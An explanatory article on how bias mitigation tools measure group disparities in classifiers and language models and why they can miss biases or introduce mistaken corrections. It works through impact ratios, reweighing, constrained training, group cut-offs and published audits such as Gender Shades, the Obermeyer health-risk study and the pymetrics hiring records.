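# Why bias mitigation tools miss some biases, and how altering a model to remove bias can teach it false correlations

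## How bias mitigation tools work and the two errors they can make

A bias mitigation tool is software or a written procedure that measures how a computer model treats different groups of people and then changes the model to narrow the differences. Developers use these tools on models that score job applicants, borrowers, patients and welfare claimants, and on the large language models behind chatbots. IBM released one of the best known, an open-source toolkit, in 2018. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, named mortgage lending, hiring and prison sentencing as the kinds of decision that made it necessary. Microsoft Research started a similar toolkit, Fairlearn, which volunteers now maintain, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022).

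### The basic terms

Many of these models are classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "interview" and "reject". To build one, a developer collects training data, a set of past cases each labeled with what is treated as the right answer, such as whether an applicant did well in the job or a borrower repaid a loan. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. The classifier also learns any bias in the labels. If supervisors underrated one group for years, for example, it learns to underrate that group too.

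A protected attribute is a trait such as race, sex, age or religion on which the law or ethics forbids unjustified differences in treatment. Bellamy and colleagues point out that the list varies with the application, and they include caste in theirs. A proxy is another variable, or a combination of variables, that carries information about a protected attribute. A first name usually indicates sex, and a postcode can reveal a lot about race, so deleting the "sex" or "race" column does not remove that information from the data.

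A spurious correlation is an association in the data that does not reflect a cause relevant to the task and may vanish in new data. Suppose a firm did most of its hiring in spring, so that most of its successful employees applied in spring. A classifier trained on those records may score spring applications higher, even though applying in spring does not make someone a better employee. If spring applicants are mostly new graduates, the application date is also a proxy for age, and this overlap is part of what makes bias difficult to mitigate.

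### The working cycle

Suppose an employer uses a classifier to decide which applicants to interview. One hundred people apply from each of two groups, and the classifier accepts 60 from the first group and 30 from the second.

To run a tool on this case, the user first chooses the groups. In AI Fairness 360, the user has to enter which column holds the protected attribute and which of its values marks the privileged group, meaning the one with a historical advantage. The user also chooses the outcome and enters which label is favourable. The outcome here is an interview, but the gap might look quite different if it were a job offer or a starting salary.

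Next comes the fairness metric, a number that compares the groups. The simplest ones need only a count of decisions:

selection rate = people accepted ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the second group's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. These calculations use the formulas in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which governs audits of automated hiring tools in the city. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers must publish the results, but the rule sets no pass mark.

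The usual pass mark is federal. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), has since 1978 had guidelines under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact:

a group fails the four-fifths rule if its impact ratio < 0.8

Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people. The EEOC now wants to withdraw the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the guidelines, would not change, and employers would remain liable for selection procedures with an unjustified disparate impact.

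The employer's ratio of 0.5 is well short of 0.8. Three changes would each satisfy the formula. The employer could keep the first group's 60 acceptances and raise the second group's to 48. If there are only 90 interview slots, it could accept 50 people from the first group and 40 from the second. It could also cut the first group to 37, which gives a ratio of 0.81 but leaves nobody in the second group better off.

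The remaining steps are to alter the model and to measure again. The web demonstration of AI Fairness 360 ends with a report that shows the metrics before and after the correction side by side. Such a comparison is more trustworthy when the dataset covers more people. In their trials, Bellamy and colleagues split each dataset at random into training, validation and test portions 25 times, and measured how much the results varied between splits. The fairness metrics varied much more than accuracy did. They varied most in a German credit dataset of 1,000 records, and far less in a census dataset of 45,222.

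### Metrics that count mistakes

Demographic parity requires every group to have the same selection rate, which means an impact ratio of 1. It doesn't take into account who was qualified. Other metrics do, so the tool needs labels as well as decisions to calculate them. Suppose that half of each group could do the job, and that the acceptances fall as follows.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
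| Accepted, of all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Accepted, of the qualified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Accepted, of the unqualified | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The middle row is the true positive rate, and the bottom row is the false positive rate, which is the share of people who got a "yes" among those who should have gotten a "no". Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same for every group. This classifier fails on both, with a gap between groups of 40 percentage points among qualified people and 20 among unqualified people. Interpreting these rates requires knowing what "positive" stands for, because a false positive benefits the applicant in hiring but is a false accusation in a model that flags welfare claims for fraud.

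The first release of AI Fairness 360 offered more than 71 metrics, including some that a model cannot satisfy at the same time. In an early mock-up of its web page, visitors had to pick a dataset, one or two protected attributes, and one metric from a list of up to five. Even visitors who knew the field found this overwhelming, so the developers let visitors choose only the dataset.

Language models often have no applicants whose outcomes can be counted, so researchers measure bias with test questions instead. One common set, BBQ, gives a score between −1 and 1, where 0 means no bias. On another, CrowS-Pairs, an unbiased model scores 0.5. Because such scores can't be compared directly, *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) ranks the correction methods on each test and averages each method's ranks.

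### A shift in decisions and an unfair decision

If instead 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second are qualified, and the classifier accepts three-quarters of the qualified people and none of the unqualified, it again accepts 60 and 30. The impact ratio is still 0.5, but equalized odds holds exactly.

Whether the classifier is biased depends on what "bias" means. It can mean a systematic tendency to decide differently for different groups, or it can mean unfairness, which is a difference that nobody can justify. A tool measures only the difference. To call it unfair, somebody has to find out why 40 people in the second group were qualified rather than 80, whether the measure of "qualified" was accurate, and whether the job really needed what it measured.

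Researchers do not always distinguish between the meanings. Bellamy and colleagues define bias as systematic error, then narrow their interest to "unwanted bias", which favours historically advantaged groups. They also concede that their metrics do not capture all of fairness. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, treat fairness as the absence of bias. That definition is convenient for a survey of algorithms, but it hides the step where a person has to make a judgement.

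### Where a developer can alter a model

Altering a model means any deliberate change that somebody makes to it, or to what goes into it, in order to reduce bias. There are six main places to do so:

- Training data: the developer gives some past cases more weight than others (reweighing), or changes labels or other recorded values.
- Training objective: the developer adds a penalty for differences between groups, or trains the model against a second one that predicts the protected attribute from its answers.
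- Outputs: the developer leaves the model alone and moves the cut-off score, or reverses some borderline decisions.
- Weights, the numbers a model keeps from training: the developer retrains some of them on new examples or edits them directly.
- Internal activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it handles one input: the developer adds to them or scales them and leaves the weights untouched.
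- Prompts: the developer writes an instruction, for instance to disregard an applicant's sex.

Bias mitigation methods for classifiers that work on tabular data most often intervene during training. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected up to July 2022, 212 use this approach, 123 change the data and 56 correct a model after training, with some using more than one approach. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) still sorts the methods into the same three types.

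The bias mitigation tools a developer can use depend largely on their access to the model. A firm that buys a finished classifier as a sealed product can adjust only its outputs. Editing a language model's weights requires direct access to them, as *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) notes, so a business that pays to use a chatbot over the internet can change little besides the prompt.

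Some bias mitigation tools change a model's activations. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers used 7,000 pairs of sentences, one in African American English and one in standard American English, to extract a "dialect direction" from a model's activations. They then shifted language models' activations along this direction, trying six strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 because reducing bias may also make a model's language worse. Pan and colleagues needed only 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, to find the neurons (single computing units in the network) that contributed most to a model's right answers. They then multiplied the activations of those neurons by a constant whenever the model ran.

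Some people call any such alteration "model tampering", but in security research the phrase refers to a form of attack. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) describes attacks that modify weights and activations to bring out harmful abilities that developers had tried to remove. Bias mitigation uses some of the same techniques for a nearly opposite purpose.

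### Missed bias and mistaken correction

These tools can miss a bias, which means they fail to report a real, unjustified disadvantage. For example, a school that counts only the boys and girls in its choir may find equal numbers and not notice that its Saturday auditions exclude children from observant Jewish families, who stay at home that day. The employer in the hiring example could make the same mistake. If it moves the cut-offs until the classifier accepts 45 people from each group, the impact ratio will be a perfect 1.0, but it would also be 1.0 if the classifier had turned down every applicant over fifty.

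A mistaken correction is a change to a model that treats a chance or irrelevant correlation as a group effect. For example, the girls in a class score five marks below the boys on a Monday test because most of them came home late from a choir trip the night before. Their teacher notices the gap and adds five marks to every girl's tests for the rest of the year, correcting for sex when the cause was lack of sleep. A boy who sang on the trip gets no extra marks, while a girl who stayed at home gets five. Similarly, the hiring gap might exist because most of the second group applied through a website that dropped the last page of every CV. A lower cut-off for the whole group would then remain in the model after somebody had repaired the website.

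It is hard to reduce one of these errors without increasing the other. Dividing people into smaller groups can reveal a bias that larger groups conceal, but each added comparison is another chance to mistake luck for bias. In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule, women among 2,571 applicants do almost as well as men, with an impact ratio of 0.979. When the auditor divides the applicants by both race and sex, one of the 14 groups, Native American women, falls below four-fifths, with 7 of 17 selected and a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The low ratio may reflect luck or a real disadvantage, so the employer could make a mistake either by altering its model or by ignoring the figure. The rule lets the auditor leave a group this small (under 2% of the data) out of the impact ratios if the published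 summary gives the reason and the group's selection rate. The calculation also leaves out another 250 people whose sex or race the employer did not know.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some think developers should measure gaps between the groups they can name and correct the ones they find, because otherwise known gaps remain. Others argue that the tools find only the biases someone has specified, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model is fair. A third view is that developers have to know what caused a gap before altering a model to close it.

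## The case for measuring named groups and correcting the gaps

The people who build bias mitigation tools, and the regulators who want companies to use them, start from the observation that a gap between groups tends to persist until somebody measures it, when people can start to argue about it and reduce it. Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020), in *AI Fairness*, give the example of Amazon's free same-day delivery. Amazon chose postcodes with many Prime subscribers and did not consider race. In 2016 Bloomberg News compared coverage by race and found that in several large American cities Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where the service was available.

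Measurement also gives people something definite to disagree about. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime, wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the finding, and Bellamy and colleagues describe the disagreement as fundamentally about which fairness metric was right. In IBM's guidance, Mahoney and colleagues tie the choice of metric to an assumption about the world. They say a university should compare selection rates if it believes that all groups have the same ability and that any gap in test scores comes from the tests. If it believes the scores reflect ability accurately, it should compare error rates. Anyone who knows which metric the university chose can see what it assumed and object, though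 the metric can't show whether the assumption is true.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, also argue from the law that if past decisions were discriminatory, it is illegal to train a classifier on them in the ordinary way and then use it. They add that it may be illegal to use even an accurate correlation. Men have more car accidents than women, yet the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less. A bank might find that ethnicity predicts whether a borrower's family would help with repayments, but it is still not allowed to refuse loans on that basis. On this reasoning, a developer sometimes has to remove a group difference whatever its cause. People who want to know the cause first disagree on this point.

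British data protection law also supports this approach. The regulator, the ICO, advises in its guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination* that organisations should assess the risk of discrimination and take steps to prevent it when they profile people or automate decisions about them.

Supporters also argue that a corrected model should be compared with the realistic alternatives, an unaudited model or a manager reading CVs, rather than with a perfectly fair model. Mahoney and colleagues point out that human decisions are biased in many areas, often unconsciously. A developer can rerun a classifier on the same 200 CVs in minutes to see what a change would do, which nobody can do with a manager's judgement. This is a good reason to prefer a decision-maker that people can test, but it doesn't show that any particular corrected model is fairer than the people it replaces. Mahoney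 and colleagues offer no measurements of human decisions for that comparison.

### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the employer in the hiring example has records of 200 past applicants, 100 from each group, and its managers accepted 60 from the first group and 30 from the second.

Kamiran and Calders ask what the records would look like if group and outcome had nothing to do with each other. Half of the applicants belong to the first group, and the managers accepted 90 of the 200, or 45%. If the two were independent, accepted members of the first group would make up 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the records. They actually make up 30%. The weight is the expected share divided by the actual one, a formula that also appears in Holistic AI's *Reweighing*, the documentation for another toolkit:

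weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

So each accepted applicant from the first group gets a weight of 0.225 ÷ 0.30 = 0.75. The same division gives the other weights.

| | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, accepted | 60 | 22.5% | 30% | 0.75 | 45 |
| First group, rejected | 40 | 27.5% | 20% | 1.375 | 55 |
| Second group, accepted | 30 | 22.5% | 15% | 1.5 | 45 |
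| Second group, rejected | 70 | 27.5% | 35% | 0.786 | 55 |

Each group now has 45 weighted acceptances and 55 weighted rejections. During training, the procedure multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the weight of the case. If the classifier rejects someone whom the managers accepted, the penalty is twice as large when that person is from the second group (1.5 against 0.75). Kamiran and Calders expect a classifier trained on balanced data to make more balanced decisions, but the weights do not guarantee it.

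They also describe a cruder method, which they call massaging. Applied to these records, it would turn 15 of the second group's rejections into acceptances and 15 of the first group's acceptances into rejections, starting with the most borderline cases. Each group would again have 45 acceptances, but massaging would alter 30 records, while reweighing alters none. With either method, the developer needs to know people's group only during training.

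### Training under a fairness constraint

A developer can instead write the fairness requirement into the training objective. Ordinary training looks for the values of the model's internal numbers, written θ, that make its average loss as small as possible, where loss measures how wrong the answers are. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, set out the constrained version in a general form. With a single fairness requirement it comes to this:

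minimise L(θ), subject to g(θ) ≤ 0

L(θ) is the average loss, and g(θ) is the amount by which the model breaks the requirement. For the four-fifths rule in the hiring example, the developer could use

g(θ) = 0.8 × selection rate of the first group − selection rate of the second group

If a classifier selects 60% of one group and 30% of another, g is 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.18, so the classifier fails. If the second group's rate is 48% instead, g is 0 and the classifier passes.

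To find such a model, the training procedure can turn the constraint into a penalty:

minimise L(θ) + λ × g(θ)

The number λ, which is never negative, sets how large the penalty is for breaking the rule. Suppose one candidate model has a loss of 0.10 and a g of 0.18, and a second has a loss of 0.12 and a g of 0. If λ is 0.05, the first model has the lower total, 0.109 against 0.12. If λ is 0.2, the first model's total rises to 0.136, and the second model's is lower. A developer who fixes λ in advance may therefore end up with a model that still breaks the rule, because its lower loss outweighs the penalty.

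Cotter and colleagues treat the search for λ as a game between two players. The first adjusts θ to lower the total, and the second raises λ as long as the model violates the constraint. Selection rates make θ harder to adjust, because a tiny change in θ usually leaves every decision, and therefore the rate, unchanged. The first player can therefore use a smooth approximation of the constraint while the second checks the real one.

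Fairlearn includes a program that can add a fairness constraint to almost any standard training method (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, *Fairlearn*, 2023). The user might cap the difference between two groups' false negative rates. The constraint limits only what its formula measures, so it can have side effects. The model may meet this cap simply by rejecting more people from the group with the lower rate.

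### Separate cut-offs for each group

A developer who can't retrain the model can still change the cut-off score for each group. Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 50 out of 100, which is 60 people from the first group and 30 from the second. If 45 people in the first group score at least 58, and 45 in the second score at least 43, cut-offs of 58 and 43 produce equal selection rates without adding interviews. Fairlearn has a tool that searches for such cut-offs. The user picks a constraint, such as equal false negative rates, and a goal, such as accuracy, and the tool finds the cut-offs that best meet the goal while satisfying the constraint.

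Separate cut-offs are the most direct of the three methods and the hardest to defend to an applicant. Someone from the first group who scores 55 is refused an interview, while someone from the second who scores 45 gets one, only because of their group. Kamiran and Calders treat separate cut-offs as the theoretical best for other methods to approach, but decline to use them. They find it contradictory to consult the protected attribute in order to make decisions independent of it, and they warn that an organisation may have to answer for "reverse discrimination" in court. American law largely rules this method out for hiring, since the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Reweighing and constrained training are appealing largely because, although they use group membership to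 build the model, they can leave it out of the decisions.

### The toolkits and the limits their makers state

Developers can use existing software to apply these methods. AI Fairness 360 had nine correction methods in its first release, including reweighing. IBM moved the project to an AI foundation within the Linux Foundation in July 2020, and the Linux Foundation now lists ten methods. Development seems to have slowed, as Ecosyste.ms' *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)*, an index page for the code, shows no change for over a year.

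Fairlearn concentrates on two kinds of harm: a system may give one group fewer loans, jobs or other opportunities, or it may work less well for that group. Microsoft (2020), in a paper written with the accounting firm EY, recommended the toolkit to financial companies and named predatory lending and violations of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act among the harms to guard against. Fairlearn can plot several models on a chart of performance against fairness. If two models are about equally accurate, the user can choose the one with the smaller gap between groups, without correcting either model.

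Neither team promises that its tools will make a model fair. Weerts and colleagues write that unfairness has so many social and technical sources that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair. They also keep legal terms out of their documentation, because passing a fairness metric is different from complying with discrimination law. Mahoney and colleagues would use IBM's toolkit only in a "very limited setting", where a system allocates something or assesses a risk, the protected attributes are well defined, and people want a statistical notion of equal treatment. Even there they call it a starting point for discussion, and say that the tools address "only a narrow sliver" of fairness problems. They also warn that in some cases training a model on altered data can itself break discrimination law. Critics of bias mitigation tools often make the same points, and treating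 a toolkit's report as proof of fairness contradicts its developers' own warnings.

### What corrections cost and what they have achieved

Kamiran and Calders show that equalising selection rates has a price, at least on paper. Imagine a classifier that reproduces the managers' 200 past decisions perfectly. If the number of acceptances has to stay at 90, equal rates require 30 changed decisions, so accuracy falls by 15 percentage points. Their general formula for a perfect classifier is

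accuracy lost = 2 × first group's share × second group's share × gap removed

which here gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15.

Two things make the loss of accuracy less alarming. First, "accuracy" here means agreement with the managers, so if they underrated the second group, some of the 30 changes correct their mistakes. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels are biased. Second, real classifiers give many cases borderline scores. In tests on census data, changing the decisions with the most borderline scores reduced accuracy considerably less than changing decisions at random.

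Bellamy and colleagues compared the nine methods in their first release on three datasets. On the census data, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing narrowed the gaps well with little loss of accuracy. Reversing borderline decisions in favor of the disadvantaged group also narrowed the gaps, but it reduced accuracy significantly, and the IBM team called the method brittle. Two methods that adjust finished decisions to approach equalized odds had little effect. The improvements were more mixed on the COMPAS records. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal, and a developer who picks one because it worked on somebody else's data may see very little improvement.

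Some published successes are also narrower than they sound. In a tutorial, Mahoney and colleagues report that one of IBM's data-editing methods cuts the gap in favourable outcomes between white and non-white people from 10.5 percentage points to 5.1, which they call "very effective". Those figures describe the training data before and after editing, so a developer would still have to train a classifier on the edited data and measure the gap in its decisions.

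Firmer evidence comes from commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three of them in *Gender Shades* (2018). They named the companies as IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, and reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii, though IBM only halved its gap, from 34.4 to 16.7. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies did not narrow the gaps by making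 the products worse for everyone else.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that public naming pushed the other three companies to act, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos a year earlier, so they may have been improving as well. It is also unclear how much of the progress came from better data and how much from new training methods, so the study is better evidence for measuring than for reweighing or any other particular correction. The gap was also an easier kind to address, because the auditors could check the products' mistakes against known answers, and reducing those mistakes helped everybody. An employer can't check its rejections this way, because it doesn't know how the applicants it turned away would have performed.

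### More groups, better data and repeated tests

Supporters of this approach concede that a tool can miss groups that nobody entered and that it seldom reveals why a gap exists. In *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools*, Lenders and Calders (2023) reviewed six auditing tools that require no programming and found them commonly weak at detecting complex biases and helping users understand the causes. Calders also co-wrote the 2011 paper on reweighing, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

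The remedy for missed groups is to compare more groups. One of the six tools, FairVis, lets an auditor combine attributes. In a demonstration with a model that predicts high incomes, it showed a higher false negative rate for Black women than for women or Black people as a whole, meaning the model missed a larger share of the high earners among them. The dataset contained 1,555 Black women, about 10% of whom had high incomes, so the rate is based on roughly 155 people. FairVis can also suggest subgroups by itself. Separate evidence addresses whether such automated searches find biases that nobody has named.

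More comparisons require better data. Lenders and Calders report that auditors often don't know the race or gender of the people a system has judged, so they cannot calculate a group metric. Even when they have this information, the sample may be lopsided. Before *Gender Shades*, lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard collections of test photographs, so a product could score well overall while failing on many darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru had to assemble a more balanced collection before they could measure the problem properly.

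Better data can also help answer the objection that a gap may have an innocent explanation. IBM's *Standards for protecting at-risk groups in AI bias auditing* calls a hiring program unfair if it screens out significantly more women than men when the two groups are similar on the relevant hiring criteria. An auditor who follows this definition has to compare applicants with similar qualifications, which rules out some innocent explanations before anyone alters the model. The auditor can make this comparison only if the records include those criteria.

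Finally, supporters want developers to keep measuring. Job and loan applicants change over time, and a model trained on last year's applicants may treat this year's differently. Mahoney and colleagues recommend checking for bias as routinely as programmers test software after each change. Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* describes checks and corrections throughout a model's development. The city also tried reweighing on a welfare model, and the results of its pilot are evidence on whether such corrections last. If gaps remain after all this work, Weerts and colleagues accept that it may be right not to use the system.

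## The case that tools find only the biases they are told to look for

A developer can follow all of this advice and still miss a bias. Before an automated check can run, someone has to choose which groups to compare, which recorded outcome to treat as correct, which decisions to pool into one figure, and which fairness metric to calculate. The software doesn't check these choices. Critics argue that any of them can hide a bias, and that people will then mistake a clean result for proof of fairness.

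Some of these critics study measurement. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, warn that common flaws in real data can make a fairness assessment meaningless. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that auditors may certify an unequal policy if the audit starts only after an institution has chosen what its system should predict. Other critics, including Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, study how practitioners use toolkits.

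### Which groups to compare

Suppose an employer checks for bias by sex and by age. The applicants are 100 younger men, 100 younger women, 100 older men and 100 older women. The classifier selects 70 of the younger men, 30 of the younger women, 30 of the older men and 70 of the older women for interviews. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do younger and older applicants, so the impact ratio is 1.0 for each trait. Yet younger women get interviews at less than half the rate of younger men (30 ÷ 70 = 0.43), a pattern researchers call fairness gerrymandering.

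An auditor who thinks of combining sex with age will see the gap at once. But ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and most will contain too few people to measure. Software that searches for groups the auditor hasn't named may help, though a group can also be hard to see because identifying its members requires several variables together.

New York City's audits of hiring tools compare applicants by sex and race, so they produce no figure for age or disability. If applicants leave the race question blank, the city's guidance forbids employers from guessing the answer from names or addresses, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) notes.

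An audit of applicants also leaves out people who never applied. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm with such a poor reputation among women that few apply. If the women who do apply fare as well as the men, an auditor who looks only at applicants will find nothing wrong.

### Which outcome counts as the right answer

The label a metric uses to count mistakes may itself be biased. Suppose a firm tests a classifier on 200 past employees, 100 from each of two groups, and uses their performance reviews as the label. Fifty people in each group did good work, but their supervisors gave good reviews to all 50 in the first group and only 30 in the second. The classifier picks out exactly the people with good reviews.

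The model agrees with the reviews for everyone in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly when the reviews are used to define good workers. Yet it overlooks 20 of the 50 people in the second group who actually did good work, and none in the first. An auditor might still worry about the selection rates of 50% and 30%, but the firm could point to the reviews and say that the second group had fewer good workers.

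Fawkes and colleagues examined standard datasets for developing fairness methods and judged that 69% of them had a label that was an imperfect proxy for what people wanted to predict. They add that a lender can distort its own labels by charging one group higher interest. More of that group will then default, and the defaults will look like evidence that the group was a bad risk.

The best-documented case involves a commercial program that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program using the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital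 automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile of risk for the extra help. It referred anyone above the 55th to a doctor, who decided whether the patient would benefit.

The program did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. The cost predictions were almost free of racial bias. At the median score, care actually cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

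The researchers then compared patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same scores. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients because they received less care. A program that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower level of care, including the difficulty of getting to a doctor, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients.

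The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it comes from a simulation that did not change the label. The researchers started with the patients above the 97th percentile. They replaced healthier white patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. After those swaps, 46.5% of the group was Black.

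They tested the label in a separate experiment. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at whom each model placed in the top 3% of the remaining third.

| Label the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
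| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%, though the effect was much smaller than in the simulation. The model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether the change made the program less accurate depends on what the hospital wanted it to do.

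Human review did little to help. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from among those with the same scores.

### Which decisions to pool

A firm that screens applicants for many jobs can calculate one impact ratio across all the jobs or a separate one for each job. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a program that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance. If 100 people from each group applied for each job, the figures might be as follows.

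| | First group | Second group | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures are equal. In this example each group is at a disadvantage in a different job, but pooling can also hide a bias that hurts the same group in every job. Suppose the program accepts 90% of the first group and 60% of the second for warehouse work, and 30% and 20% for finance. The second group's impact ratio is 0.67 in both jobs. If 100 people from the first group apply for warehouse work and 200 for finance, the program accepts 90 + 60 = 150 of the 300. If 225 people from the second group apply for warehouse work and 75 for finance, it accepts 135 + 15 = 150, also out of 300.

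Combined data can also suggest a bias that mostly disappears when the data are split into groups. In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and the gap largely disappeared when statisticians compared men and women within each department. An official who adjusted admissions decisions to close the overall gap would have missed its main cause, which was the difference in where men and women applied.

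Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling concealed gaps in a real product. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. Applicants play online games that are supposed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The classifier then marks applicants "recommend" or "do not recommend". The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

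Over all positions together, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. That gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.90. Asian and Hispanic applicants also passed the four-fifths rule, and researchers from pymetrics had already published a similar result. American guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested the positions one by one. They counted a position as adverse to a group if it failed the rule and the gap was too large to put down to luck. For the second condition they used a standard test:

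z = difference in selection rates ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. If z is at least 1.96, chance alone would produce so large a gap at most about one time in 20. For the warehouse job in the table, z is 0.20 ÷ 0.071 = 2.8, so that job would count as adverse.

For Black applicants, 772 positions had enough data to test, and 136 of them (17.6%) were adverse. Running that many tests will produce some false alarms, so Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and requires stronger evidence than a single test would, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to at most 5%. After the correction, 82 positions (10.62%) were still adverse to Black applicants, and these positions received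 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of 883 positions were adverse.

Pooling positions by job type also hid most of this. In computer and mathematical jobs, Black applicants had a combined impact ratio of 0.809, just enough to pass, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after the correction.

Pymetrics had set out to remove bias from every model it made. Outside researchers funded by the company had earlier inspected seven models and found that the training procedure did constrain the models to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models, so they can't explain why gaps appeared anyway. They also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Their results would justify an investigation under American law but don't prove that any employer broke the law.

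About 60% of applicants had no race on record, and employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. The 10.62% is a share of only the 772 positions that the researchers could test. They expect that they undercounted the adverse positions, which seems right for the total number, but the percentage among the 974 untested positions could be higher or lower than 10.62%.

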